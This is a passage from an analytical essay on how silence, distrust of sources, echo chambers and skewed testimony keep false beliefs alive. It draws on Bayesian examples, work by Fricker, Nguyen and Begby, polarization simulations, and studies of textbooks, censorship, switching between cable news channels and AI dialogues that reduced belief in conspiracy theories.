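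Whether silence is good evidence that something has not happened depends on what Goldberg, in *Relying on Others*, calls the coverage reliability of one's community (Gerken 2012, *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others*). Goldberg gives five conditions under which a belief based on silence is reliable enough to count as knowledge if it is also true. A source must exist that would report on the matter, it must be good at finding out and reporting such things, and it must have had enough time to do so. The source must also have reported nothing, and any report it made would have had to reach the person who holds the belief. The belief that a star player was not traded a week ago easily meets these conditions. The belief that poverty has not fallen may fail the second, because there is no particular day on which a slow fall becomes news.

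The same point can be put in terms of Bayes' rule. Let *k* be the probability that a person would have heard about something if it were true, and assume for simplicity that nobody would report it if it were false. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of

$$\frac{P(\text{silence}\mid \text{true})}{P(\text{silence}\mid \text{false})}=1-k$$

If *k* is 0.95, silence cuts the odds to a twentieth. If *k* is 0.05, it hardly changes them.

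Solomon might well argue that if women could do advanced mathematics, he would have heard of one who did. If he starts at even odds and puts *k*, the chance that he would have heard, at 0.95, his confidence that women can do it falls to 5%. But if the village library doesn't stock books by women and no one ever mentions a woman mathematician, so that *k* is really 0.05, his confidence should fall only to 49%. His mistake is easy to understand, because news of fires, deaths and grain prices reaches him within a day. He has good evidence that his neighbours pass things on, but all of it comes from subjects they are willing to discuss.

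Selective suppression misleads people more than general suppression does. People who know that a censor controls all their news will not conclude much from what is missing. If the censor removes only one subject, they have good reason to trust their newspapers, and the more they trust them, the more readily they will take silence on that subject to mean there was nothing to report.

Readers can also double-count silence. Suppose someone reads three newspapers and thinks each has an 80% chance of covering a massacre abroad. All three would miss it only 1 time in 125 if they work independently, but 1 time in 5 if they all depend on the same press agency for foreign news.

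People also find it hard to judge from silence how many others disagree. Radha, the wife who believes that she deserves her husband's beatings, has never heard anyone say otherwise. If ten people in her life privately think her husband is in the wrong, and each has a 2% chance of ever saying so in front of her, there is an 82% chance that she never hears it from any of them. If she assumes that each person who disagreed would have a 50% chance of speaking up, she would put that chance at about one in a thousand and conclude that there can't be ten such people. Each of the ten could make the same mistake about the other nine.

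### Slavery and the people who knew most about it

Sometimes the people with the best evidence stay silent or are silenced. In the United States before the Civil War, nobody knew more about what slavery was like than enslaved people, but slaveholders controlled much of what they could tell others. South Carolina made it a crime in 1834 to teach a slave to read or write, and courts in most slave states did not let black witnesses testify against white people. A slave whose master might punish him for complaining would probably tell a plantation visitor that he was content, whether or not he was. A visitor who collected a hundred such answers would learn almost nothing from them, but might well believe he had investigated thoroughly.

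The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has used slavery and its abolition to study how societies change their minds about morality. Anderson (2013) notes in *The Social Epistemology of Morality* that belief in a right not to be enslaved became a nearly worldwide consensus during the nineteenth century, and that most people now regard this as moral learning. She asks how anyone can know that it was learning, and not merely a change of opinion, without assuming that today's opinion is correct.

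Defenders of slavery formed their views on it largely by talking to one another. In her 2016 chapter *The social epistemology of morality*, Anderson treats social power as a source of bias in moral thinking and looks for methods strong enough to counteract it. One is contentious politics, in which people do more than argue with the claims of the powerful and actively resist them. Resistance also gives onlookers evidence that conversation had not. A slave who says he is content may be lying to protect himself, but one who risks his life to escape is very unlikely to be content. Bikhchandani and colleagues similarly suggest that actions may be more credible than words.

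Anderson also has a case where argument on its own was not enough. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, begins with William Henry Brisbane, a Baptist minister and slaveholder in South Carolina who edited a proslavery paper. In 1835 he read a chapter of a moral science textbook by Francis Wayland, who criticised slavery as a violation of the slaves' right to personal liberty. It shook him. He found that he could not refute Wayland without giving up his own republican principles, but he went on justifying slavery anyway. (He later freed his slaves and became an abolitionist.)

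Brisbane is quite unlike Solomon, because he had met the opposing argument, knew that he couldn't answer it, and had slaves to lose. Missing testimony can explain why many white people who never owned a slave thought slavery was mild, but it explains much less about why owners thought so, since they saw it every day. The history also can't isolate the effect of excluding the slaves from the discussion, because slaveholders had a great deal of money at stake, and a war, rather than a change of mind among the owners, freed most of their slaves.

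### When people speak and hearers do not believe them

Some former slaves did publish accounts of their lives, but many white readers doubted them. When Frederick Douglass published his in 1845, two white abolitionists wrote introductions to vouch for him. Miranda Fricker calls what such speakers face testimonial injustice. Goldberg (2010) explains in *Comments on Miranda Fricker's Epistemic Injustice* that a hearer commits this injustice when he gives a speaker's word less credibility than it deserves because of a prejudice against a group he thinks the speaker belongs to. Fricker calls the central case an "identity-prejudicial credibility deficit". Goldberg disputes parts of her theory of testimony, but he agrees that the injustice is real and important.

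Such a deficit can cancel out a lot of evidence. Suppose five former slaves independently describe how an overseer treated them, and each is right 90% of the time. Each report then has a likelihood ratio of 9, so together they should multiply a hearer's odds by 59,049. A prejudiced hearer who thinks such people are right only 55% of the time gives each report a ratio of about 1.2, so all five multiply his odds by less than 3. If the same hearer neglects copying, he may let five neighbours who repeat one planter's opinion multiply his odds by 243, because he treats each as an independent report with a ratio of 3.

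Fricker also argues, in Goldberg's account, that people whose word others keep doubting lose confidence in their own judgement. Some will presumably stop speaking up, and someone like Solomon will then hear even less from them and be even more inclined to think that there was nothing to hear.

Prejudice is essential to Fricker's definition, which makes Solomon difficult to classify. If a woman told him she had found an error in one of his library's mathematics books, he would probably doubt her, because everything he has heard indicates that women are bad at mathematics.

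## How trust in sources protects a false belief

If the woman showed Solomon the page containing the error, he could check the working himself, and it wouldn't matter whether he trusted her. He can't check most of what people tell him this way, so he has to judge the speaker along with the claim. When someone contradicts one of his beliefs, either the belief is false or the speaker is unreliable. The surer he is of the belief, the more likely it will seem that the speaker is unreliable.

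### One denial changes two opinions

Let *F* be a false claim that a listener believes with 95% confidence. He thinks any given source has a 60% chance of being reliable. A reliable source always gives the right answer about *F*, and an unreliable one answers at random. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann use sources of this kind in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003).

Now an outsider denies *F*. If *F* is false, the probability of a denial is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If *F* is true, only an unreliable source would deny it, and then only half the time, so the probability is 0.2. The listener's new probability that *F* is false is

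$$P(\text{not-}F\mid\text{denial})=\frac{0.05\times 0.8}{0.05\times 0.8+0.95\times 0.2}=\frac{0.04}{0.23}\approx 17\%$$

The same denial also changes his opinion of the outsider. A reliable source would have denied *F* only if it were false, so

$$P(\text{reliable}\mid\text{denial})=\frac{0.6\times 0.05}{0.23}\approx 13\%$$

The listener's probability for not-*F* has risen by 12 percentage points, and his trust in the outsider has fallen by 47. He has followed Bayes' rule on both questions, though he would seem to an onlooker to have dismissed the outsider. If a listener who still held *F* at 95% heard an insider affirm it, his trust in that insider would rise from 60% to 74%.

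His opinions of the insider and the outsider can also affect what he believes about other subjects. Suppose he assumes that someone who is reliable about *F* is reliable in general. Before either of them spoke, either one's testimony on an unrelated question would have had a likelihood ratio of 4. After both have spoken, the insider's testimony has a ratio of about 6.7 and the outsider's about 1.3.

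### Why distrust alone does not last

Three independent outsiders who deny *F* would change his mind. Each denial multiplies the odds on not-*F* by 4, so three of them raise the odds from 1:19 to 64:19, or 77%. His trust in each of the three also recovers, to 58%, because he now thinks they were probably right. After six denials he would be more than 99% sure that *F* is false. This kind of distrust delays the correction of a false belief, but it can't preserve the belief for life if he keeps meeting independent people who deny it.

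The false belief can survive if he thinks the outsiders repeat one another. If he believes all three got their opinion from the same teacher, he counts them as one source, and his probability for not-*F* stays at 17%. This is the opposite of correlation neglect, in which people treat copied reports as independent.

A warning could protect the belief even better. If people he trusts have told him that outsiders will deny *F* whether or not it is true, a denial has a likelihood ratio of 1, and his probability for not-*F* stays at 5% however many outsiders he meets. He doesn't even have to be sure that the warning is right. If he gives it a probability of *w*, and otherwise treats outsiders as before, the likelihood ratio of *n* denials in a row is

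$$\frac{w+(1-w)\,0.8^{n}}{w+(1-w)\,0.2^{n}}$$

With *w* at 0.5, one denial raises his probability for not-*F* to 7%, and two raise it to just under 8%. Each further denial lowers it, and after ten it is 5.5%. It falls because the warning led him to expect outsiders to agree, whereas ten independent sources who are each right 80% of the time would all be right only about one time in nine.

Oddly, an outsider who agreed with *F* would do the belief more harm than one who denied it. If nine outsiders denied *F* and a tenth affirmed it, the listener would know that the warning was false. The nine denials would regain their full weight, and he would be more than 99.9% sure that *F* is false. (Few real warnings are so exact, and he could always decide that the tenth outsider was an exception.)

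### Echo chambers

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes people who don't hear outsiders from people who have learned to distrust them. An epistemic bubble is a network that leaves out relevant voices, often by accident. Nguyen imagines someone who gets his news from friends who are all reliable professors of aesthetics. He would hear about every development in avant-garde art but might miss his country's slide into fascism. An echo chamber is a community whose members trust one another far more than they trust outsiders. Members must share certain core beliefs, including reasons to distrust outsiders.

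The listener who has never met the three outsiders is in a bubble, and talking with them would bring his confidence to 77%. The same conversation would hardly change the mind of a listener who thinks that they copy one another, or would deny *F* regardless, because he is in something like an echo chamber. Nguyen points out that conspiracy theories can have this effect. People who deny climate change, for example, may attribute the testimony of many independent scientists to a single source.

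He takes his main example from Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella, who studied the American radio host Rush Limbaugh and other conservative media. Limbaugh attacked the mainstream media as a whole and explained opposing views to his listeners in ways that discredited anyone who held them.

In some groups, evidence against a belief even strengthens it. Members of an online forum believed that a pizza restaurant housed a child sex trafficking ring run by prominent Democrats. One of them, Edgar Welch, entered the restaurant with an assault rifle to investigate, found no captive children and surrendered to the police. The other members concluded that he was a paid actor and took this as further evidence of the conspiracy.

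Suppose a listener is 95% sure of *F*, and an insider's affirmation raises his confidence to 98.7%. The insider also predicts that outsiders will deny *F* whether or not it is true. If a reliable insider's predictions always come true and an unreliable insider's come true half the time, the outsiders' denial raises the listener's trust in the insider from 74% to 85% and his confidence in *F* to 99.3%. The denial has this effect only if it was hard to predict. Anyone can predict that people will disagree about a contested subject, and if an unreliable insider would have predicted the denial too, it gives the listener no further reason to trust the insider or believe *F*.

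Several researchers have argued that fears about echo chambers are exaggerated, because most people see news from across the political spectrum. Nelson and Webster, for instance, found that American liberals and conservatives visit the same news sites for similar amounts of time. Nguyen replies that this is evidence only against bubbles, since people can read a newspaper every day and distrust all of it. He is right that data on site visits don't measure trust, but his reply doesn't establish how many people live in echo chambers.

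Evidence that members could check for themselves would persuade them despite their distrust, as the error in the mathematics book could persuade Solomon. But Nguyen thinks such evidence is rare. Even a climatologist who processes her own data relies on statisticians, chemists and the programmers who wrote her software.

Solomon's village is mostly a bubble. Nobody has taught him to distrust outsiders in general. But he would doubt a woman on abstract subjects, so a male traveller who told him that women are good at mathematics might change his mind more than a woman who said the same.

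### Whether a warning adds anything

Begby (2021), in *Evidential Preemption*, examines speakers who make a claim and warn their audience that others will contradict it. He argues that whenever it is rational to accept the claim, it is also rational to accept the warning, which neutralises the contrary testimony when it arrives. His reason is that a hearer who trusts the speaker about the claim must also trust the speaker's assessment of the evidence for it, and the speaker has evidently considered what the others say and still makes the claim.

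In *Against Evidential Preemption*, Butzer (2024) objects that a warning mostly affects when the hearer learns of the disagreement. Suppose a listener is 95% sure of *F* because Smith told him, and he considers Jones an ordinary source, reliable with probability 0.6. If Jones denies *F* without any warning, the listener's confidence falls to 83%. If Smith first warns him that Jones will deny *F*, Butzer thinks his confidence should fall to 83% at once, because he has already learned that Jones disagrees. Jones's denial then changes nothing, but the listener ends up with the same confidence he would have had without the warning.

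How much the warning should lower trust in Smith depends on who disagrees with him. Butzer imagines a professor of constitutional law who tells her students that other people will defend a Supreme Court decision she considers wrong. The students can reasonably ignore most of those people, and could have done so without the warning. If she says instead that other professors of constitutional law will defend the decision, she gives her students a reason to doubt her.

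The philosopher Thomas Kelly made a related objection, which Butzer discusses. In his example, two equally good experts are each ready to warn a listener against the other, and a coin toss decides which one he meets first. It seems absurd that his final belief should depend on the coin. Begby agreed about this case but replied that preemption works best when the listener has good reason to trust Smith and knows nothing about Jones's credentials. Butzer answers that even then the listener should take Jones's disagreement into account as soon as he hears of it.

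Butzer seems to be right about a bare prediction of disagreement. But he deliberately leaves aside what Begby calls source discrediting, and many real warnings also explain why the others will disagree. "Jones will deny it" leaves the likelihood ratio of Jones's denial at 4, while "Jones would deny it even if it were true" reduces it to 1 for anyone who believes it. Begby expects preemption to work best when there is a plausible story about why others would be wrong or would want to mislead. Most of the protection comes from this story about the source, and how much it gives depends on how good the listener's reasons are for believing it.

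### Solomon at university

Arpaly and Fricker think that Solomon should give up his belief once he meets brilliant women at university. Begby argues that they have misunderstood what Solomon believes. "Women are worse at abstract thinking" is more like "ducks lay eggs" than "all ravens are black", and people accept that ducks lay eggs even though only female ducks do. Solomon presumably knows that people differ. Begby imagines that he has a cousin, Ron, who is especially obtuse and whom he ranks no higher than most women. Solomon's belief is therefore about the average, and one brilliant woman doesn't refute it.

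A hundred brilliant women at the university don't refute Solomon's belief that women are less able on average either, because the university selected them for their ability. Suppose he thinks that men's ability averages 100 and women's 90, both with a standard deviation of 15, and that the university admits everyone above 120. It would then admit about 9% of men and 2% of women, but the admitted men would average about 127 and the admitted women about 126. Solomon should therefore expect the women in his classes to be practically as good as the men, and they are. He would expect the same if men and women were equally able in general, so the women's performance is almost no evidence for either view over the other.

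Many of Enke's participants went wrong by ignoring selection. Solomon takes it into account, and this allows him to keep a false belief.

His time at university could still correct an extreme prejudice. If he thought that women averaged 55, he would expect roughly one woman for every 12,000 men, and a single seminar could show him that he was badly wrong. Begby points out that he could respond by shrinking the gap he believes in without giving it up, so he would still be prejudiced, though less than before.

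The number of women at the university is better evidence about Solomon's stereotype than the ability of those women. If men average 100 and women 90, he should expect women to make up about a fifth of the students, as long as equal numbers of men and women apply and the university treats them alike. If women make up half, he has a reason to doubt his stereotype, but if they make up a tenth, he learns little until he finds out how many girls had the schooling to apply.

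The best evidence would come from women whom nobody had selected for ability. Begby accepts that meeting women from a broader range of the population might require Solomon to change his mind. Suppose Solomon tested 100 randomly chosen pairs of a man and a woman who had had the same schooling. If his view were right, the woman would do better in about 32 pairs. If she did better in 50, the result would favour equality by about 1,150 to 1, enough to outweigh the odds of 243 to 1 that he got from his five neighbours. But his stereotype gives him no reason to think he needs to run such a test.

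### Checking sources against one's own opinions

Solomon could also try to find out which of his sources deserve trust. The natural way is to check how often each one is right, but on many subjects he can only compare what they say with what he already believes.

The economists Matthew Gentzkow, Michael Wong and Allen Zhang, in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, show that small biases in people's own observations can then lead to large and lasting differences in whom they trust. Suppose that the truth favours the political left on half of all questions and the right on the other half. A man on the right can form a rough impression of his own on each question. He is correct 60% of the time when the truth favours the right and 50% of the time when it favours the left, so his impressions favour the right on 55% of questions instead of 50%. A neutral source that is correct 80%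 of the time will agree with him on 53% of questions. A partisan source that always favours the right, whatever the facts, will agree with him on 55%. If he takes his own impressions as a fair check, he will trust the worthless source more than the good one, and further comparisons will only make him surer. (He might notice that the partisan source never once favours the left, which ought to make him suspicious.)

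In *How Good Is Your Evidence and How Would You Know?* (2018), Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow simulated people who have to estimate how good their evidence is. They compared judging a source by how its reports turned out with judging it by whether its reports matched what the person expected, and found conditions in which no strategy helped. Liars can exploit people who judge sources by their expectations. In *A Reputation Game Simulation* (2022), by Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm, agents detect lies partly by comparing a message with their own beliefs, so a liar tells his victim a slightly altered version of what the victim already thinks. Echo chambers also formed in this simulation, though Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm caution that some of its effects may come from their modelling choices.

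The philosopher Erik Olsson simulated groups of people who adjust their trust in one another in this way, and the groups could polarize, splitting into camps with lasting opposite beliefs. In his model a source can also be worse than random. If a listener thinks that an outsider is right only 30% of the time, the outsider's denial of *F* has a likelihood ratio of 3/7 for not-*F*, so it makes the listener more confident in *F*.

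The agents in Olsson's model tell each other what they believe but not why. Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks*, point out that most simulations of opinion leave out reasons, although real debates are full of them. Distrust might do less damage among people who shared their evidence.

### A community that shares its evidence and still splits

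O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, tested how trust in sources can protect a false belief, with a dispute about Lyme disease in mind. Some doctors believe that the infection can persist after a short course of antibiotics and that long courses help. Most disagree. Both sides apparently want to help patients and can read the same studies, but the majority regards the minority as quacks, and the minority suspects its critics of serving insurance companies. Allen Steere, who first identified the disease, received death threats from patients.

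The simulation works like the earlier one, with treatment A and the slightly better B, but has no propagandist or policy makers. Each scientist starts with a random level of confidence that B is better and sees everyone's results. If they all trust one another, they always end up agreeing, usually that B is better.

O'Connor and Weatherall then made trust depend on agreement. A scientist who hears of a result *E* from a colleague no longer takes it as certain. She uses Jeffrey's rule, which averages what she would believe if *E* had happened and what she would believe if it hadn't, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. That likelihood depends on the distance *d* between her confidence in B and her colleague's, and on a number *m* that sets how fast trust declines with distance. In the version where scientists simply ignore people they distrust, the rule works out as

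$$P_{\text{new}}(H)=(1-dm)\,P(H\mid E)+dm\,P(H)$$

when *dm* is at most 1, where *H* is the claim that B is better. So she moves only a fraction 1 − *dm* of the way that Bayes' rule would take her. If *dm* is 1 or more, she does not move at all.

Suppose B works 60% of the time, *m* is 2, and two scientists have confidence in B of 0.6 and 0.3. The first treats ten patients with B and seven recover, which raises his confidence to 0.88. The second would rise to 0.68 if she trusted him completely, but she rises only to 0.45. Both have moved towards the truth, but the gap has grown from 0.3 to 0.43, so she will give his next result even less weight. If she had started at 0.2, she would have moved to 0.27. The gap would then be 0.61, and she would stop listening to him. Because she prescribes A, her own results would teach her nothing about B, and she would stay at 0.27 unless his later results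 were bad enough to bring his confidence close enough to hers for her to listen again.

O'Connor and Weatherall simulated communities of 2 to 20 scientists with 1 to 100 tests per round, a success rate for B of between 50.1% and 80%, and *m* between 0 and 3, with 1,000 runs for each combination. Overall, 50% of runs ended in a lasting split, 40% in agreement on the truth and 10% in agreement on the falsehood. They warn against taking these shares too seriously because they depend on the chosen settings. A run also counts as a split if even one scientist permanently holds out. More distrust produced more splits and left more scientists with the false belief. In a second version, scientists treat a result from someone they strongly distrust as evidence for the opposite conclusion. Splits were then slightly more common, and the doubters in them ended up more than 99% sure that B was worse.

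When *m* was 1, the scientists always agreed in the end, though on average this took two or three times as long as with full trust. A split lasts only if people who disagree enough have no influence on each other. The main difference from the listener who met three outsiders is that he noticed they agreed with one another, which restored some of his trust in them. The scientists compare themselves with each colleague separately, so nineteen colleagues who all disagree with one doubter have no more influence on her than one would.

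Everyone in this simulation is honest, so distrust can only do harm, but in the real world it is often useful. O'Connor and Weatherall cite a similar simulation by Holman and Bruner in which one scientist is permanently biased, and the others do better if they can learn to discount his results. They suggest that scientists could instead become wary of sources whose results persistently differ from most other people's. Their simulation shows that distrust of this kind is enough to split a community, but it can't show that this happened with Lyme disease.

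Begby argues in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers* that polarization within a group and polarization between groups can together produce echo chambers, and that neither requires bad reasoning.

### Distrust that spreads from one subject to another

Americans who doubt climate science also tend to think that widespread gun ownership carries little risk, though neither belief follows from the other. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, extended their simulation to see whether distrust alone could produce such bundles of beliefs. Each scientist now has two unrelated problems and judges colleagues by both. The distance between two people is

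$$d=\sqrt{(p_1-q_1)^2+(p_2-q_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are one person's levels of confidence on the two problems and $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the other's. The greatest possible distance is now about 1.41 instead of 1. As a result, lasting splits become possible once *m* exceeds about 0.71.

In one set of runs, half the scientists were certain of the truth about the first problem, half were certain of the falsehood, and all of them started with random opinions on the second. If *m* is 1, a scientist whose confidence on the second problem is 0.5 is more than 1 away from a colleague in the other camp at 0.6, so she ignores him or even updates against him. A colleague from her own camp at 0.9 is only 0.4 away, so she gives his results 60% of their full weight. She therefore learns from the colleague whose opinion on the second problem is further from hers. As a result, the two camps can settle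 on different answers to that problem, and which camp gets it right is a matter of chance.

Weatherall and O'Connor ran each setting 1,024 times and measured how strongly the two beliefs were correlated when the community had split on both. The correlation was always higher than in matching runs where people decided how much to trust others separately for each problem. This also held when both beliefs formed from scratch, and when there were three problems instead of two. Greater distrust generally led to fewer true beliefs. Very strong distrust weakened the correlation, because the community could then split into four camps, one for each combination of answers.

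The first belief can also stand for a fixed identity, such as a political party, since nobody in those runs changes it. There is some evidence that people extend trust this way. Weatherall and O'Connor cite a 2019 experiment by Marks and colleagues, who found that people put less trust in someone with a good record on an unrelated task if they thought that person didn't share their politics.

These results depend on the assumption that every disagreement adds to the distance between two people. Weatherall and O'Connor point out that people might instead judge others by the subject on which they agree most. Two people who disagreed about vaccines but both knew a lot about gardening would then have a reason to listen to each other. Discussing a new subject could increase their trust but not reduce it.

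## What happens to beliefs when people's sources change

If skewed testimony causes false beliefs in real people as well as in simulated ones, people's beliefs should change when their sources do. Comparing people who chose their own sources isn't enough to test this. Viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel, disagree with viewers of its rival CNN about many things, but they may have chosen Fox News because of what they already believed. The test is better when someone else chooses the source. Governments have chosen sources for whole generations of schoolchildren, and researchers have chosen them for paid volunteers.

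### Beliefs learned at school

Between 2004 and 2010, the Chinese government introduced new school textbooks with the explicit aim of shaping young people's ideology. Provinces switched in different years, so *Curriculum and ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) could compare students who had used the new books with students who had used the old ones, in a survey of 2,000 students at Peking University.

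A simple comparison would mix the effect of the books with other differences between provinces. In an invented example, one province switched to the new books in 2006 and another in 2008. Among students who started high school in 2005, who all used the old books, 50% in the first province trust officials and 47% in the second. That 3-point gap must have some other cause. Among students who started in 2007, only those in the first province used the new books. If the gap between the provinces is 10 points for these students, the estimated effect of the books is 7 points. The estimate assumes that the gap would have stayed at 3 points without the new books.

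The books often had the effect the government wanted. Cantoni and colleagues found that students who had used them trusted government officials more, were more sceptical of free markets, and held different views on political participation and democracy. The students surveyed were at Peking University, one of the hardest in China to get into, so the effect was not confined to weak students. But the government had also changed the college entrance exams to match the books, and everyone in the survey had done very well in those exams, so some may have given the answers they had learned to give. The evidence on whether the books also changed students' behaviour was mixed.

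Research in Germany has a much longer follow-up. From 1933 to 1945, young Germans learned antisemitic ideology at school and in the Hitler Youth. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used a representative survey that asked Germans about their attitudes to Jews in 1996 and 2006. Sokol (2015) reports that the survey asked seven such questions, and that 17% of all respondents blamed Jews for their own fate and 21% wanted to deny them equal rights.

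Germans who grew up under the Nazi regime were much more antisemitic than those born before or after them. Average views of Jews were also much more negative among people born in the 1920s and 1930s, so the difference did not come only from a few extremists. Someone born in 1930 was 15 when the regime fell and 76 during the second survey, so the belief could outlast its original source by sixty years. Old age alone can't explain this, because people born earlier were even older but less prejudiced.

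The effect was largest in districts that had voted for antisemitic parties before the First World War. Voigtländer and Voth think that schooling probably did more than radio or cinema, and they suggest that confirmation bias may have made the lessons more effective where prejudice already existed. But unbiased Bayesian updating would produce the same pattern. If the lessons have a likelihood ratio of 3 for every child, a child who starts out 2% sure of a claim becomes 6% sure, while one who starts out 20% sure becomes 43% sure.

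The German results count against the idea that removing the skew is enough. After 1945 these people could hear the truth about what they had learned, yet many kept their beliefs for life. But part of the skew remained. The Nazis had murdered or driven out most of Germany's Jews, so few Germans could get to know any, and prejudiced people in those districts still had prejudiced neighbours. In an earlier working paper, *(Re-) Shaping Hatred*, Voigtländer and Voth (2012) found signs that parents passed antisemitic attitudes on to their children. The surveys can't show how much of the persistence came from such neighbours and how much from early lessons that later evidence failed to outweigh. They also can't fully separate the effects of schooling from those of everything else this generation went through, including the war.

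### Access to what was missing

A censor's audience is like the distant listener who never hears about failed rituals. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) gave university students in Beijing free tools for getting past China's internet censorship and followed them for 18 months. The experiment ran from 2015 to 2017 with 1,400 students, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre on China's economy. A randomly chosen control group got no tools. For four months, the researchers also encouraged some of the students who had the tools to visit Western news sites that China blocks.

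Access led students to look up politically sensitive information only when it came with encouragement, and they kept reading it after the encouragement stopped. Their beliefs then changed on many subjects. They became more sceptical of the government's performance and more pessimistic about China's economic growth, and more of them planned to leave for graduate school abroad. A summary by Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship, combines all the outcomes into one ranking and reports that the typical student who got both the tools and the encouragement rose from the 47th percentile to the 56th. If those outcomes follow a bell curve, that is a shift of a little over a fifth of a standard deviation.

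These students had probably not searched for the missing news because they didn't know it was worth finding. A fixed dislike of foreign news would not explain why four months of encouragement had such a lasting effect. Yang said in an interview with the American Economic Association, "We need to tell people where to look." Chen and Yang found that students passed some of what they learned on to others, but the effect was small. They calculate that China's censorship could survive even if many citizens gained access to uncensored news, because so few would look for it or tell others about it.

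The experiment shows that people's beliefs change with their sources, but not that the new beliefs are more accurate. Western newspapers also select their stories, and a student who treats their coverage of China as a representative sample could become too pessimistic about the country.

Unlike most of the Beijing students, Fox News viewers know that other channels exist. In *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla (2025) recruited regular viewers who were willing to switch to CNN and paid a randomly chosen group of them to do it. According to News Literacy Matters' *Can changing your media diet change your attitudes* (2022), these viewers earned $15 an hour for up to seven hours a week and also took paid quizzes that checked whether they were watching. The experiment lasted about a month in 2020, while President Donald Trump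 was running for re-election.

A month of CNN changed some of these viewers' views, though it should have had little effect if they were in one of Nguyen's echo chambers. Those who switched liked Trump less than those who kept watching Fox News and were more supportive of voting by mail, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. They did not change their party or their attitudes to race, climate change and policing.

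They also became less likely to agree that Fox News would discuss bad things Trump had done. Broockman and Kalla call this selective reporting "partisan coverage filtering". Picot's *Priority Theme Spotlight* describes it as reporting information according to whether it helps the network's side. Unlike the distant listener, these viewers had discovered that some reports were missing. Most of them still went back to their old viewing habits when the payments stopped, and most of the effects faded.

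A person who only added up evidence would not lose a month's worth of it so quickly. The viewers may have forgotten what they saw on CNN, or new reports from Fox News may have outweighed it. They may also choose a channel for company, habit or enjoyment, so learning that it leaves things out would give them only a weak reason to stop watching. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also included only people who were willing to watch CNN for money, and those who would refuse presumably distrust it most.

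### Believers who argue with a chatbot

Students and viewers who get a new source may never come across the particular fact that would change their minds. A chatbot can answer whatever reason a person gives for a belief. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested this with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The model then argued against the theory for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. The control group talked to it about something else, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

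In the first experiment, with 774 people, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. In the second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. When the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, the participants' belief had not changed significantly since the end of the conversation. Even if everyone who did not reply had returned to their original belief, the effect would have been 12.7 points.

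A few participants named a theory that was unambiguously true, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments. They did not become significantly less confident in it, though the model had the same instructions for them. A professional fact-checker rated 128 claims from a sample of the conversations and found 127 true and one misleading.

Later experiments by the same team tested which parts of the conversation matter. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, had 1,290 believers talk to a GPT-4 model in one of eight versions of the experiment. The original version lowered belief from 80.5 to 69.6. Each of the others changed one thing:

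| Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Original conversation | 10.9 |
| The model informs and doesn't try to persuade | 11.6 |
| Answers about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants are told it is a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants are told the model will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Rated sentence leaves out the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
| Participants rate the belief before giving details of their evidence | 10.3 |
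| The model tries to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed clearly from the original. The others may still have had some effect, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points. Removing the facts also removed the sources and much of the precision, so the result can't show which of these losses caused the difference. Without the facts, the model mostly told stories, drew analogies and asked people to think of the victims.

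In a second experiment, 903 believers talked to a newer model, GPT-5.2, about their theory or about something unrelated, or read a single message it wrote for them. The conversation about the theory lowered belief by 14.6 points, the single message by 11.8 and the unrelated conversation by 1.4, so most of the effect doesn't require a conversation.

Among participants in the full conversation, the average rating fell from 80.5 to 65.9. A person who moved that far by Bayes' rule would have treated everything the model told him, taken together, as only about twice as probable if the theory is false as if it is true, and would still think the theory was probably true. Individual changes varied widely. Of the 1,058 people from the first experiment whose explanations the researchers analysed, all from versions with facts, 584 had lowered their ratings and 474 had not. In the second experiment,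 23% of those who began above the midpoint of the scale ended below it.

### Distrust in these conversations

Conspiracy believers are a standard example of people in echo chambers, yet many of them accepted arguments from an outsider. One possible reason is that the people who warned them about journalists and scientists had not warned them about chatbots. *Just the Facts* combines its data with those of the original experiments and finds that the effect grew by about two points for each step on a seven-point scale of trust in AI, but was still 10.7 points among people whose trust was well below average.

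In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 people talk to a chatbot and told some of them it was a human expert. Belief fell by similar amounts in both groups, though Boissin told PsyPost that the effects were modest for each person. The title of another experiment, on conspiracy theories about health, states its conclusion: *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs Not Because of but Despite Being Perceived as AI*.

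In *Just the Facts*, the conversation also lowered belief among the quarter of participants whose friends and family agreed with them most, by 7.3 points more than an unrelated conversation did. These results suggest that many conspiracy believers were closer to Nguyen's epistemic bubble than to his echo chamber, and had never heard a good answer to their particular reasons. We can't infer much from them about people who would refuse to talk to the chatbot, or who organise their lives around a theory, because the participants were paid to take part in online studies and the original experiments did not recruit from conspiracy groups.

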